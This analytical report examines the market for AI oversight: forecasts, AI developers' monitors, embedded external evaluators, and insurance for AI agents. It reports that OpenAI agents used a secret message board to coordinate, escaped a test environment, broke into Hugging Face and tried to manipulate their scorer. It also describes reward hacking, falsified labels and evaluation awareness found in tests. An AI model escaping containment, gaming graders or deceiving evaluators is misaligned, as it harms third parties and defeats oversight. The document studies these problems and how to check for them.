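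Frontier Economics also estimated that customers might have spent between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than they did. The top of this range is almost five times the bottom, so the estimate of unmet demand is imprecise. Frontier's *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists four barriers to the market's growth: buyers lack information, some of the benefits go to people other than the buyer, the future of AI is uncertain, and firms fail to coordinate. The first two are the credence-good and externality problems, which growth in the use of AI would not remove.

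The roadmap describes the quality of assurance services as "currently unclear". It cites a World Privacy Forum report that found up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The government considered the market too immature to accredit firms or certify their methods, so it decided to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the skills assurance workers need. For some time, customers will have to choose between auditors without much official help.

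### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasters who appear to be sizing the same market can differ by a factor of almost 90.

| Forecast | What it includes | Where and when | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, guardian agents | AI systems that supervise agents | World, 2030 | Over $3 billion |
| Gartner, securing AI | Protection of models, data and agents | World, 2030 | $16.4 billion |
| Gartner, "other security software" | Securing AI plus unrelated products | World, 2030 | $37.6 billion |
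| Frontier Economics | AI assurance, at past growth rates | UK, 2035 | £6.53 billion |
| UK government | AI assurance, if barriers to AI use fall | UK, 2035 | Over £18.8 billion |

The highest figure in the range comes from a 2024 paper by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. It puts the global market for AI assurance at $276 billion in 2030 and argues that Britain could earn over £18 billion a year from it by then. The paper covers firms that work on the safety, security and reliability of AI products. Making AI reliable is a large part of ordinary software development, so a broad reading of that definition could include much work that customers would not consider monitoring or auditing.

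Reclassifying spending can also raise forecast growth. In June 2026 Gartner began counting spending on securing AI as part of "other security software" in its main security forecast. Its forecast for that segment changed from growth slowing from 7.3% in 2026 to 3.6% in 2030 to growth accelerating from 16.3% to 20.1% over the same period, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth that still trails software*. The blog calls the whole segment "the securing AI segment" and predicts that it will be the largest item in business security by 2029, although securing AI accounts for less than half of the segment's forecast $37.6 billion in 2030.

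Forecasts can lose their conditions as other companies repeat them. In *Taking a first step*, the consultancy Deloitte writes that guardian agents "will represent up to 15%" of the agentic AI market by 2030, and then explains how to implement them. Gartner had written "at least 10 to 15%" and has since lowered its estimate. AgilePoint, a software vendor that appears in Gartner's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (Litan and Plummer, 2026), gives away copies of the guide and advertises a market of over $3 billion "growing at 46%" a year. MarketsandMarkets expects that rate for all AI agents, but guardian agents would have to grow by about 130% a year to go from under $115 million in 2026 to $3.2 billion in 2030.

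Gartner may help create the "guardian agent" category by naming it. The security staff who summarised its guide adopted the term because companies refer to Gartner's guides when they invite bids and approve purchases, though they stated that this was not an endorsement of the analysis. A security chief who has never felt the need for a guardian agent may soon find it on a standard list of requirements, and vendors will then describe their products in the same words. This could lead to some of the forecast spending even if the products prevented few losses. But the guide also lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google as suppliers, so a buyer can meet the new requirement without buying from a specialist.

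## AI developers as buyers

A company that buys an AI agent can wait until other customers have tried it. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot, because they run their newest models on their own systems before anyone else has them. A failure there could expose source code or corrupt the training of the next model, so developers have the strongest technical need for oversight. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they could build their own monitors because they employ many of the people best able to do it.

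### Monitors from inside, tests from outside

OpenAI builds monitors for its own use. According to AI News, it used its GPT-5.4 model to monitor its internal coding agents. An outside vendor would find it hard to win this business because OpenAI gives outsiders its models' unedited *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem, only by agreement. A monitor can catch more if it reads that text.

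OpenAI uses outside groups mainly for testing. Since GPT-4, it has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups looked at how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived people or undermined oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work and hack computers.

The terms of such tests have limited their value as public evidence. METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Testers can also be short of time, as when Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of the next flagship model, Astra. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also remarked in 41 to 51% of samples that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo concluded that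 the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents were working on an internal safety test. They coordinated through a secret message board, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to get a high score. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents kept going after they had found the answers. They then tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating.

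Hugging Face, an outside company, was harmed first, and its costs do not appear in OpenAI's accounts unless OpenAI compensates it. OpenAI also lost the use of the test, because a score from agents that had stolen the answers does not measure their safety.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their own analysis. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to review, along with 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Even if they had divided the messages and files equally and skipped the transcripts, each of them would have had to read about eight items a minute for eight hours a day.

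The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. Cotra told Sabin that they did not believe this agent had deceived them but had no way to confirm it. The review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but weaker evidence of how long the problem had existed.

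By August OpenAI had paused work on Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the slowdown was because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz thinks the misalignment mattered more than the break-in, so the break-in may not be the only reason for the slowdown.

In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI states that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial, error and reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and that the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment.

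These changes took computing power and staff time and caused delays at OpenAI, but they brought no obvious revenue to a monitoring vendor. A nonprofit tested the monitors, and OpenAI runs them itself. Cotra's diagnosis also gives containment vendors little reason to expect sales. She calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants models that are no longer motivated to cheat, which would require developers to change how they train them.

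The incident strengthened the case for giving external evaluators earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. But the timing supports the argument, because the agents did their damage inside OpenAI's development process, too early for a test just before release to prevent it.

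### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four such arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's evaluators include Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they work.

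| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Its results, subject to narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of monitors planned | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions |
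| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, on released models only |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses |

Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot with OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic likewise gives six METR employees equipment and workspace, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator should not own shares in the developer it evaluates.

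METR has other funding. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which it plans to spend partly on risk assessments and incident investigations. It also gets some use of AI models for free. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that thieves stole a METR access key and used $600,000 worth of AI models, and that METR was not paying for that usage. An evaluator that takes no fees can still come to depend on free models, especially if it now needs AI agents to read its evidence.

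Both developers picked their evaluators, much as the Gujarat factories picked their auditors. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, within a training run that the two have agreed on.

Evaluators have won better terms since June on what they may publish. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive details but cannot veto its reports. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose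 the refusal.

Transluce has accepted a tighter limit: it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models caused the next break-in, Transluce could report its findings in full to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public or to OpenAI's customers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors, which also call for time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, but somebody has to decide how long it can last.

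Critics consider the access OpenAI gives assessors much narrower than Altman promised. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem free to talk to employees, points out Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

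Anthropic's arrangement looks broader, but it has critics too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. NPR reports that one recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

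Transluce's pilot is not a sale, because OpenAI gets the work free. Of OpenAI's four pilots, Goodfire's comes closest to being one. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. At Anthropic, the consultancy Accenture also works as an evaluator, probably for a fee, since it is a commercial firm.

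If the report about Goodfire is right, OpenAI was willing to pay a lot for tools that help it understand its own models, and it would get most of the benefit from them. A public evaluation of OpenAI's weaknesses benefits other people more, which may be why charities fund so much of this work.

### What a full audit would include

The September promises of access resemble a plan that Brundage and colleagues published in January. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, so three of OpenAI's four assessors had helped describe a role similar to the one they later took on.

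The plan would replace private contracts with a standard process. Under private contracts, the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Auditors would check the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole company because a model can cause harm without going on sale, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

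Auditors would have access to the models' internals and see how the company trains them and allocates its computing power. They would also read records of safety decisions and interview staff. The company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises, or an AI system could summarise documents that the auditors may not read. July's investigators had a similar problem with summaries, because they had to trust agents they could not fully check.

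The paper's four *AI Assurance Levels* describe how much confidence a reader can place in the result:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
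| 3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's pilots go deeper than a typical pre-release test, but each covers only one part of the company's work, so none alone amounts to Level 2. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to that level. Neither arrangement is close to Level 4, partly because an AI's honesty is hard to verify. In the July review, three experts could read the agents' reasoning and still could not be certain that their AI assistant had been honest.

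Brundage and colleagues expect many people to benefit from such audits. Users would get safer products, and investors, insurers and governments could check claims that they now have to accept on trust. Developers would find it easier to sell AI for uses where mistakes are dangerous. These benefits are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them, and spreading them so widely makes it harder to find someone to pay. If an audit of OpenAI helps thousands of its business customers a little, none of them has much reason to order one. OpenAI could recover the cost through its prices, provided a good audit made customers more willing to buy from it.

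### Apollo Research becomes a company

*The First Year of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) describes Apollo as an evaluation organisation that wanted to help governments and AI developers deal with deceptive AI. A charity initially sponsored Apollo and gave it a legal home. Apollo then became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its investors but also has a stated public purpose.

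One attraction of the change was access to capital. Research by AI agents can use large amounts of computing power, and Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks private investors will often provide money faster than charities. Customers can also help a company learn how agents fail, because monitoring thousands of real coding agents should reveal more kinds of failure than researchers can invent in a laboratory.

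Apollo Research now sells a monitor called Watcher, which it advertises on its website above its research articles. One of these, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), announced that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's known evaluation clients are AI developers. It has assessed OpenAI models and, in May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark. Much less is known about who pays for Watcher, how many agents they monitor with it, or whether any of them have renewed. Apollo's reputation among developers is therefore weak evidence of demand from ordinary companies.

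The combination creates a conflict of interest. If Apollo reports that OpenAI's safeguards miss bad behaviour, companies that use OpenAI's coding agents have a new reason to buy Watcher. But Apollo also needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access again. These incentives push Apollo in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific claims by a developer and publish the results. That would help, because outsiders could at least see which claim Apollo had tested and what it found.

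### Few buyers and free suppliers

As a rough estimate, the market for embedded evaluation would be worth $30 million a year if ten developers each hosted a team of six evaluators all year and paid the full cost, assuming $500,000 per evaluator including overheads. That is about what F5's forecast implies for Zenity alone, and less than half of what METR raised in six months. If each developer hosted four such teams, the total would be $120 million, only 2.5% of what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI in 2027.

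A small market can support good firms, but AI developers have unusual power as buyers. An evaluator with two clients that each pay $3 million would risk half its income if a report angered one of them, whereas an accounting firm with 100 similar clients would risk 1%. Developers also control access to their systems, so even an evaluator that charges nothing can lose its work. Apollo took a job from OpenAI even though it had said the terms fell short of Apollo's own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

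Evaluators also have some bargaining power. Amodei and Altman publicly promised outside scrutiny, and few organisations have both the skill and the reputation to provide it. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and with $71 million in commitments it can afford to refuse bad terms. The right to describe those terms publicly gives evaluators further leverage, because a developer that refuses access has to expect the refusal to be reported.

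Charitable funding makes evaluators less dependent on their clients, but it also makes it harder for commercial firms to charge for evaluations. An auditor that needs $1 million for a four-month assessment has to compete with a respected nonprofit that charges nothing. The auditor could offer more staff or a faster report, or accept liability for mistakes, which a nonprofit might be unable to afford. Developers might also pay for private work that improves their models, as Goodfire's does. Neither option guarantees much money for public audits.

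Recurring budgets have not appeared yet. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Evaluators have begun to agree on how to describe their working conditions. Transluce will report the limits on its access using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This would let readers compare how much freedom evaluators had, but not how good their judgements were.

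Evaluators could still earn money by building what they learn from developers into products for ordinary companies. Coding agents are the most promising case. Apollo's research with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for. A coding agent at a bank might similarly change a test so that bad code passes, and a monitor built by people who have studied the problem should be better at catching this.

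Much of the rest will be harder to transfer. An evaluator inside OpenAI can compare versions of a model during training, read its raw reasoning and question the engineers. The bank rents a finished model and may see only the agent's actions and a summary of its reasoning, so methods that depend on raw reasoning will not work there. Confidentiality terms may also stop an evaluator from using what it has learned in a product. The invoice company's problems are more ordinary, such as paying the same bill twice, and an expert on deceptive AI has no particular advantage over an accounting software firm in solving them.

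## Insurers as buyers and as a source of demand

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has to pay for them, so it has a financial reason to find out how well its customers control their agents. It can buy tests itself, or refuse to insure companies that do not buy them. Demand of this kind would develop in four steps:

1. An older policy covers AI losses silently, because its wording neither names nor excludes them.
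2. The insurer notices the risk and excludes it.
3. The customer looks for affirmative coverage, which states expressly that it pays for losses caused by AI.
4. The new insurer asks for tests, controls or monitoring before it sets a price.

By late 2026, AI exclusions were spreading quickly in the United States. Insurers also sold affirmative AI policies, but most companies had not bought one, so no insurer had yet asked them for tests.

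### Exclusions spread faster than new cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 was silent, meaning that it came from policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded agents. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which certifies and insures agents and would gain if more insurers required certificates. The paper cites a survey of the Lloyd's of London insurance market in which nearly half of respondents thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Insurers that wrongly believe their customers manage the risk adequately have little reason to ask for tests.

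In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published six forms for excluding generative AI. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted the resulting state filings and found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A filing lets an insurer use the wording in one state, so the count does not measure how many customers have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, expects insurers to start using the forms soon (quoted in Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

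The broadest form removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it. This form matters less to the company with the invoice agent, because a payment to a fraudster is neither an injury nor damage to property. That company would claim on its crime, cyber or professional policies. According to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), AI exclusions are spreading through professional policies as well, and most customers have not checked their cover.

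A company that does not know it has lost cover will not look for a replacement. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), thinks insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her new company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI, so she benefits from the gap she describes. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has also raised concerns, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

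Some insurers now sell the missing cover. In September, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, one of a series of changes it had announced in June (Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized companies that use agents (Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Trout and colleagues found separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, but described them as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

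In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders said they needed cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a company that now pays $100,000 a year for insurance, a 10% increase is $10,000. That money has to cover the expected AI losses, the insurer's costs and any tests the insurer orders, so it would not pay for a $50,000 audit. The survey is better evidence that companies worry about AI than that they would pay to have it examined.

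### A plan for insuring agents

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030, but only if they first build eight things. The right-hand column of the table lists the oversight products each one would probably help.

| Component | What it involves | Products it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | A shared database of failures and near misses | Monitoring |
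| Catastrophe models | Estimates of failures that hit many customers at once | None directly |
| Standards | Minimum controls that an auditor can check | Audit |
| Contract wording | Common definitions and exclusions | Monitoring, to show what caused a loss |
| Choice of customers | Questionnaires, audits and hostile tests | Audit |
| Pricing | Premiums that reflect test results and use | Audit and monitoring |
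| Loss control during the policy | Repeated tests and help with repairs | Audit, monitoring and containment |
| Incident response and claims | Stopping the agent and finding the cause | Containment and monitoring |

Several of these depend on each other. For example, an insurer cannot enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model unless the customer kept records showing where the fault began. Insurers would also have to share data they usually guard from competitors.

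Insurers usually enter a new market with low limits and raise them as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles about every four months. If agents can complete one-hour tasks when a yearly policy begins, they could complete eight-hour tasks by the time it ends. Lawsuits may take years to settle, so past claims would mostly involve agents that nobody uses any more.

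It is also unclear whether the risk is rising or falling. From 2023 to 2025, AIUC's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

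Instead of waiting for claims, Trout and colleagues would use tests to estimate the probability of a loss. In simplified form, their premium is

premium = severity × probability × exposure / (1 − profit margin)

with further adjustments for the system, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. Suppose the invoice agent handles 50,000 bills a year, and tests suggest that it makes one serious overpayment in 10,000, at an average cost of $9,400. The expected loss is 5 × $9,400, or $47,000. With a profit margin of 20%, the premium is $58,750.

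Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security. On a premium of about $58,800, the full discount would save about $14,700 a year, much less than the $180,000 that Microsoft's Agent 365 costs for 1,000 employees. A discount alone would therefore rarely pay for a monitoring product. Insurers can put far more pressure on companies by refusing to cover those without certain controls.

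### When many customers have the same fault

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one supplier's model could cause losses at thousands of insured companies at once. Most developers of AI applications keep a second supplier in reserve, which limits the damage from an outage but may not help if a model makes subtle mistakes that no one notices at first.

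Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why selling more policies does not solve this problem. Suppose each policyholder has a 2% chance of a $1 million loss in an ordinary year, so the average claim per policy is $20,000. If the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of that average is about $4,400 with 1,000 policies and $440 with 100,000. Now suppose that in one year out of 100, a faulty model causes a $1 million loss at 27% of policyholders, roughly the average share of one of the three suppliers. The average claim in that year is $270,000. However many policies the insurer sells, the standard deviation cannot fall below

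√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($270,000 − $20,000) = about $24,900

which is more than the average claim in an ordinary year. The insurer must hold enough capital for the bad year and charge customers for it.

Insurers currently set low coverage limits and exclude failures at the model supplier. These exclusions could create demand for detailed records. If an invoice agent pays the wrong company, the insurer may blame the model, and the customer will have to show that the fault lay in its own settings. To settle the dispute, someone might have to run the same request on the model without the customer's software and check which documents the agent had read. Logs that omit prompts and tool arguments, as OpenTelemetry's do by default, would be of little use.

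### ElevenLabs' insured voice agents

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells software for building voice agents, announced the first insurance policy for such agents that depends on an AIUC-1 certificate. The policy covers what the agents do when ElevenLabs' customers deploy them, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, lists financial losses from invented answers and data leaks among the risks covered. Traditional insurers back the policy.

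AIUC-1 has specific technical requirements. To limit invented answers, for example, a company needs safeguards such as filters that check replies against source documents, and the agent must pass third-party tests. AIUC revises the standard and requires new technical tests every quarter, and it requires a full review of controls each year. By contrast, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention invented answers and will probably change only about every five years. Trout and colleagues, who make this comparison, disclose their connection to AIUC and acknowledge that its standard is more burdensome for customers. AIUC-1 also does not cover the controls of model and cloud suppliers.

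Bridge Middle East reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, an average of about 417 per category. Even if an agent passed 417 tests in a row, its true failure rate on tests of that kind could be as high as one in 140, at 95% confidence. The tests simulate attacks, so ordinary calls should go wrong much less often, but a company that handles thousands of calls a day would still want to monitor them.

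The certificate also has to represent very different agents. Customers have deployed more than three million agents with ElevenLabs' software, for work such as sales, support and scheduling. A bank could connect its agent to customer accounts, while a hairdresser might connect one only to a calendar. The tests are good evidence about the safeguards all these agents share, but weaker evidence about what a particular customer has added.

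In FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents*, Kvist says insurers trust the certificate enough to cover companies that earn it. The ElevenLabs case therefore shows that all four steps can lead to the sale of an audit. But ElevenLabs bought the audit as a supplier of agents, and its one certificate now reassures customers who have millions of agents between them. If those customers accept it in place of their own audits, insurance will lead to a few large audit sales to suppliers and hardly any to deployers.

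### Pricing by what an agent did

A certificate contains little information about how each customer uses an agent. Xu and colleagues propose basing the premium on records of the agent's actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. Insurers have no large set of agent claims, so the researchers simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. They also used 1,000 real records of coding agents from the SWE-smith collection.

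The software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores five features: how hard the action is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action came in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent. It multiplies the other four scores by the first, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

In one example, a coding agent has to repair software that reads dates and then run a change on a company's live database. Of its ten actions, only two alter anything. The repair scores 0.08 and the database change 0.62, mainly because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. The calculation then goes as follows:

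- The task's risk score is 0.6 × the average score + 0.4 × the worst score, or 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.29.
- A formula with two adjustable numbers converts this into a 22.1% probability of a loss.
- The company has $29,200 at stake, so its expected loss is $6,453.
- The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327.
- The premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

Nobody would pay $12,324 to insure a single task with $29,200 at stake. In the same paper, a human review costs a typical software company $80 and would pay for itself if it cut the expected loss by just over 1%. The method also flags the database change before it runs. For a task like this, the record is much more useful for deciding when to stop the agent than for pricing insurance.

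Pricing matters more when customers differ in risk. In the simulation, a flat premium made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and gave some financial companies a subsidy of up to $55,000. For example, three companies might use agents to file documents and expect losses of $2,000 each, while a fourth uses one to move money and expects to lose $74,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge each of them the average, $20,000.

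| Low-risk customers left | Flat premium | Overpayment by each low-risk customer | Subsidy to the high-risk customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $20,000 | $18,000 | $54,000 |
| 2 | $26,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| 1 | $38,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 0 | $74,000 | – | $0 |

Each time a low-risk company drops its policy, the price rises for the rest, until only the high-risk company remains. Records of what the agents do would let the insurer charge the low-risk companies $2,000 and keep them as customers. Similarly, in Bauer's model of professional firms, a competent firm's share of the gains from certification rose from 49% to 97% when the insurer fully audited each firm instead of charging them all the same price.

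On the real coding records, stopping risky actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, and required reviewing 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule that intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of tasks and left that loss at about $5,000. Changing the premium had no effect on these losses, since a premium only moves the cost to someone else.

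The dollar figures are much less certain than the case for looking at records. Xu and colleagues calculated the losses from their own rules, and their simulation generated each agent's actions from the same hidden risk that the method then tried to estimate. That helps explain why activity-based pricing cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. On 5,000 real coding records, the risk score predicted failure only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

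The simulated insurer also struggled to stay solvent. With the allowance for bad cases used in the example, premiums covered claims and administration only 23.8% of the time. A full allowance increased this to 79.8% but would have raised the example's premium to about $25,000. The method works only for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions, such as an invoice agent, and not for a general assistant with access to everything.

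### What insurers did for electrical safety

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing new kinds of fire. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Insurers no longer fund it, but retailers and wholesale buyers still look for its mark. Electrical codes require certain products to have a certificate from UL or another approved organisation.

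Trout and colleagues describe how one of UL's standards became a legal requirement. In 1996 UL published a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required such devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Better wiring and newer houses may account for part of the decline.

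UL is an encouraging precedent for independent auditors, because demand for its tests continued after insurers stopped funding it. But unlike a toaster, an agent keeps changing after someone buys it, so its certificate needs renewing much more often. This could mean more work for auditors but also higher costs for their customers.

UL also had the backing of many insurers. If each insurer required a different certificate for agents, a company might have to repeat its audit whenever it changed insurer.

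### What insurers did for cyber security

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, since it deals with software that changes constantly and attackers who adapt. Trout and colleagues report evidence that insurers can improve their customers' security. Insurers came to agree on minimum controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Over eight years, the best-performing quarter of US cyber insurers paid out, on average, a 29% smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market did. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap in that share between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. In a survey of German businesses, losses at insured companies grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy.

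These figures do not show how much of the difference came from better security. An insurer can reduce its claims and increase its profits by choosing careful customers, without making anyone safer. It can also lower its ratio of claims to premiums by charging more. The insured German companies may already have been more careful before they bought insurance. Trout and colleagues reasonably think price alone cannot explain the large gaps between insurers, but customer selection could explain much of what remains.

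Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm. One reason is that insurance can encourage crime, since a criminal may expect an insured victim to pay a ransom. Another is that when insurers compete hard for customers, one that insists on expensive controls can lose business to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think earlier minimum requirements could have reduced the damage from the ransomware surge.

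Cyber insurance also covers only between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses, and only 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured company. The evidence suggests that a strict insurer can get its own customers to adopt a few well-chosen controls, but it gives little reason to expect insurance to improve security across the economy. It also shows that companies need not buy a required control from a specialist. A company can meet an insurer's requirement for a second login check with whatever its existing software supplier includes.

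### Questionnaires, audits and monitoring

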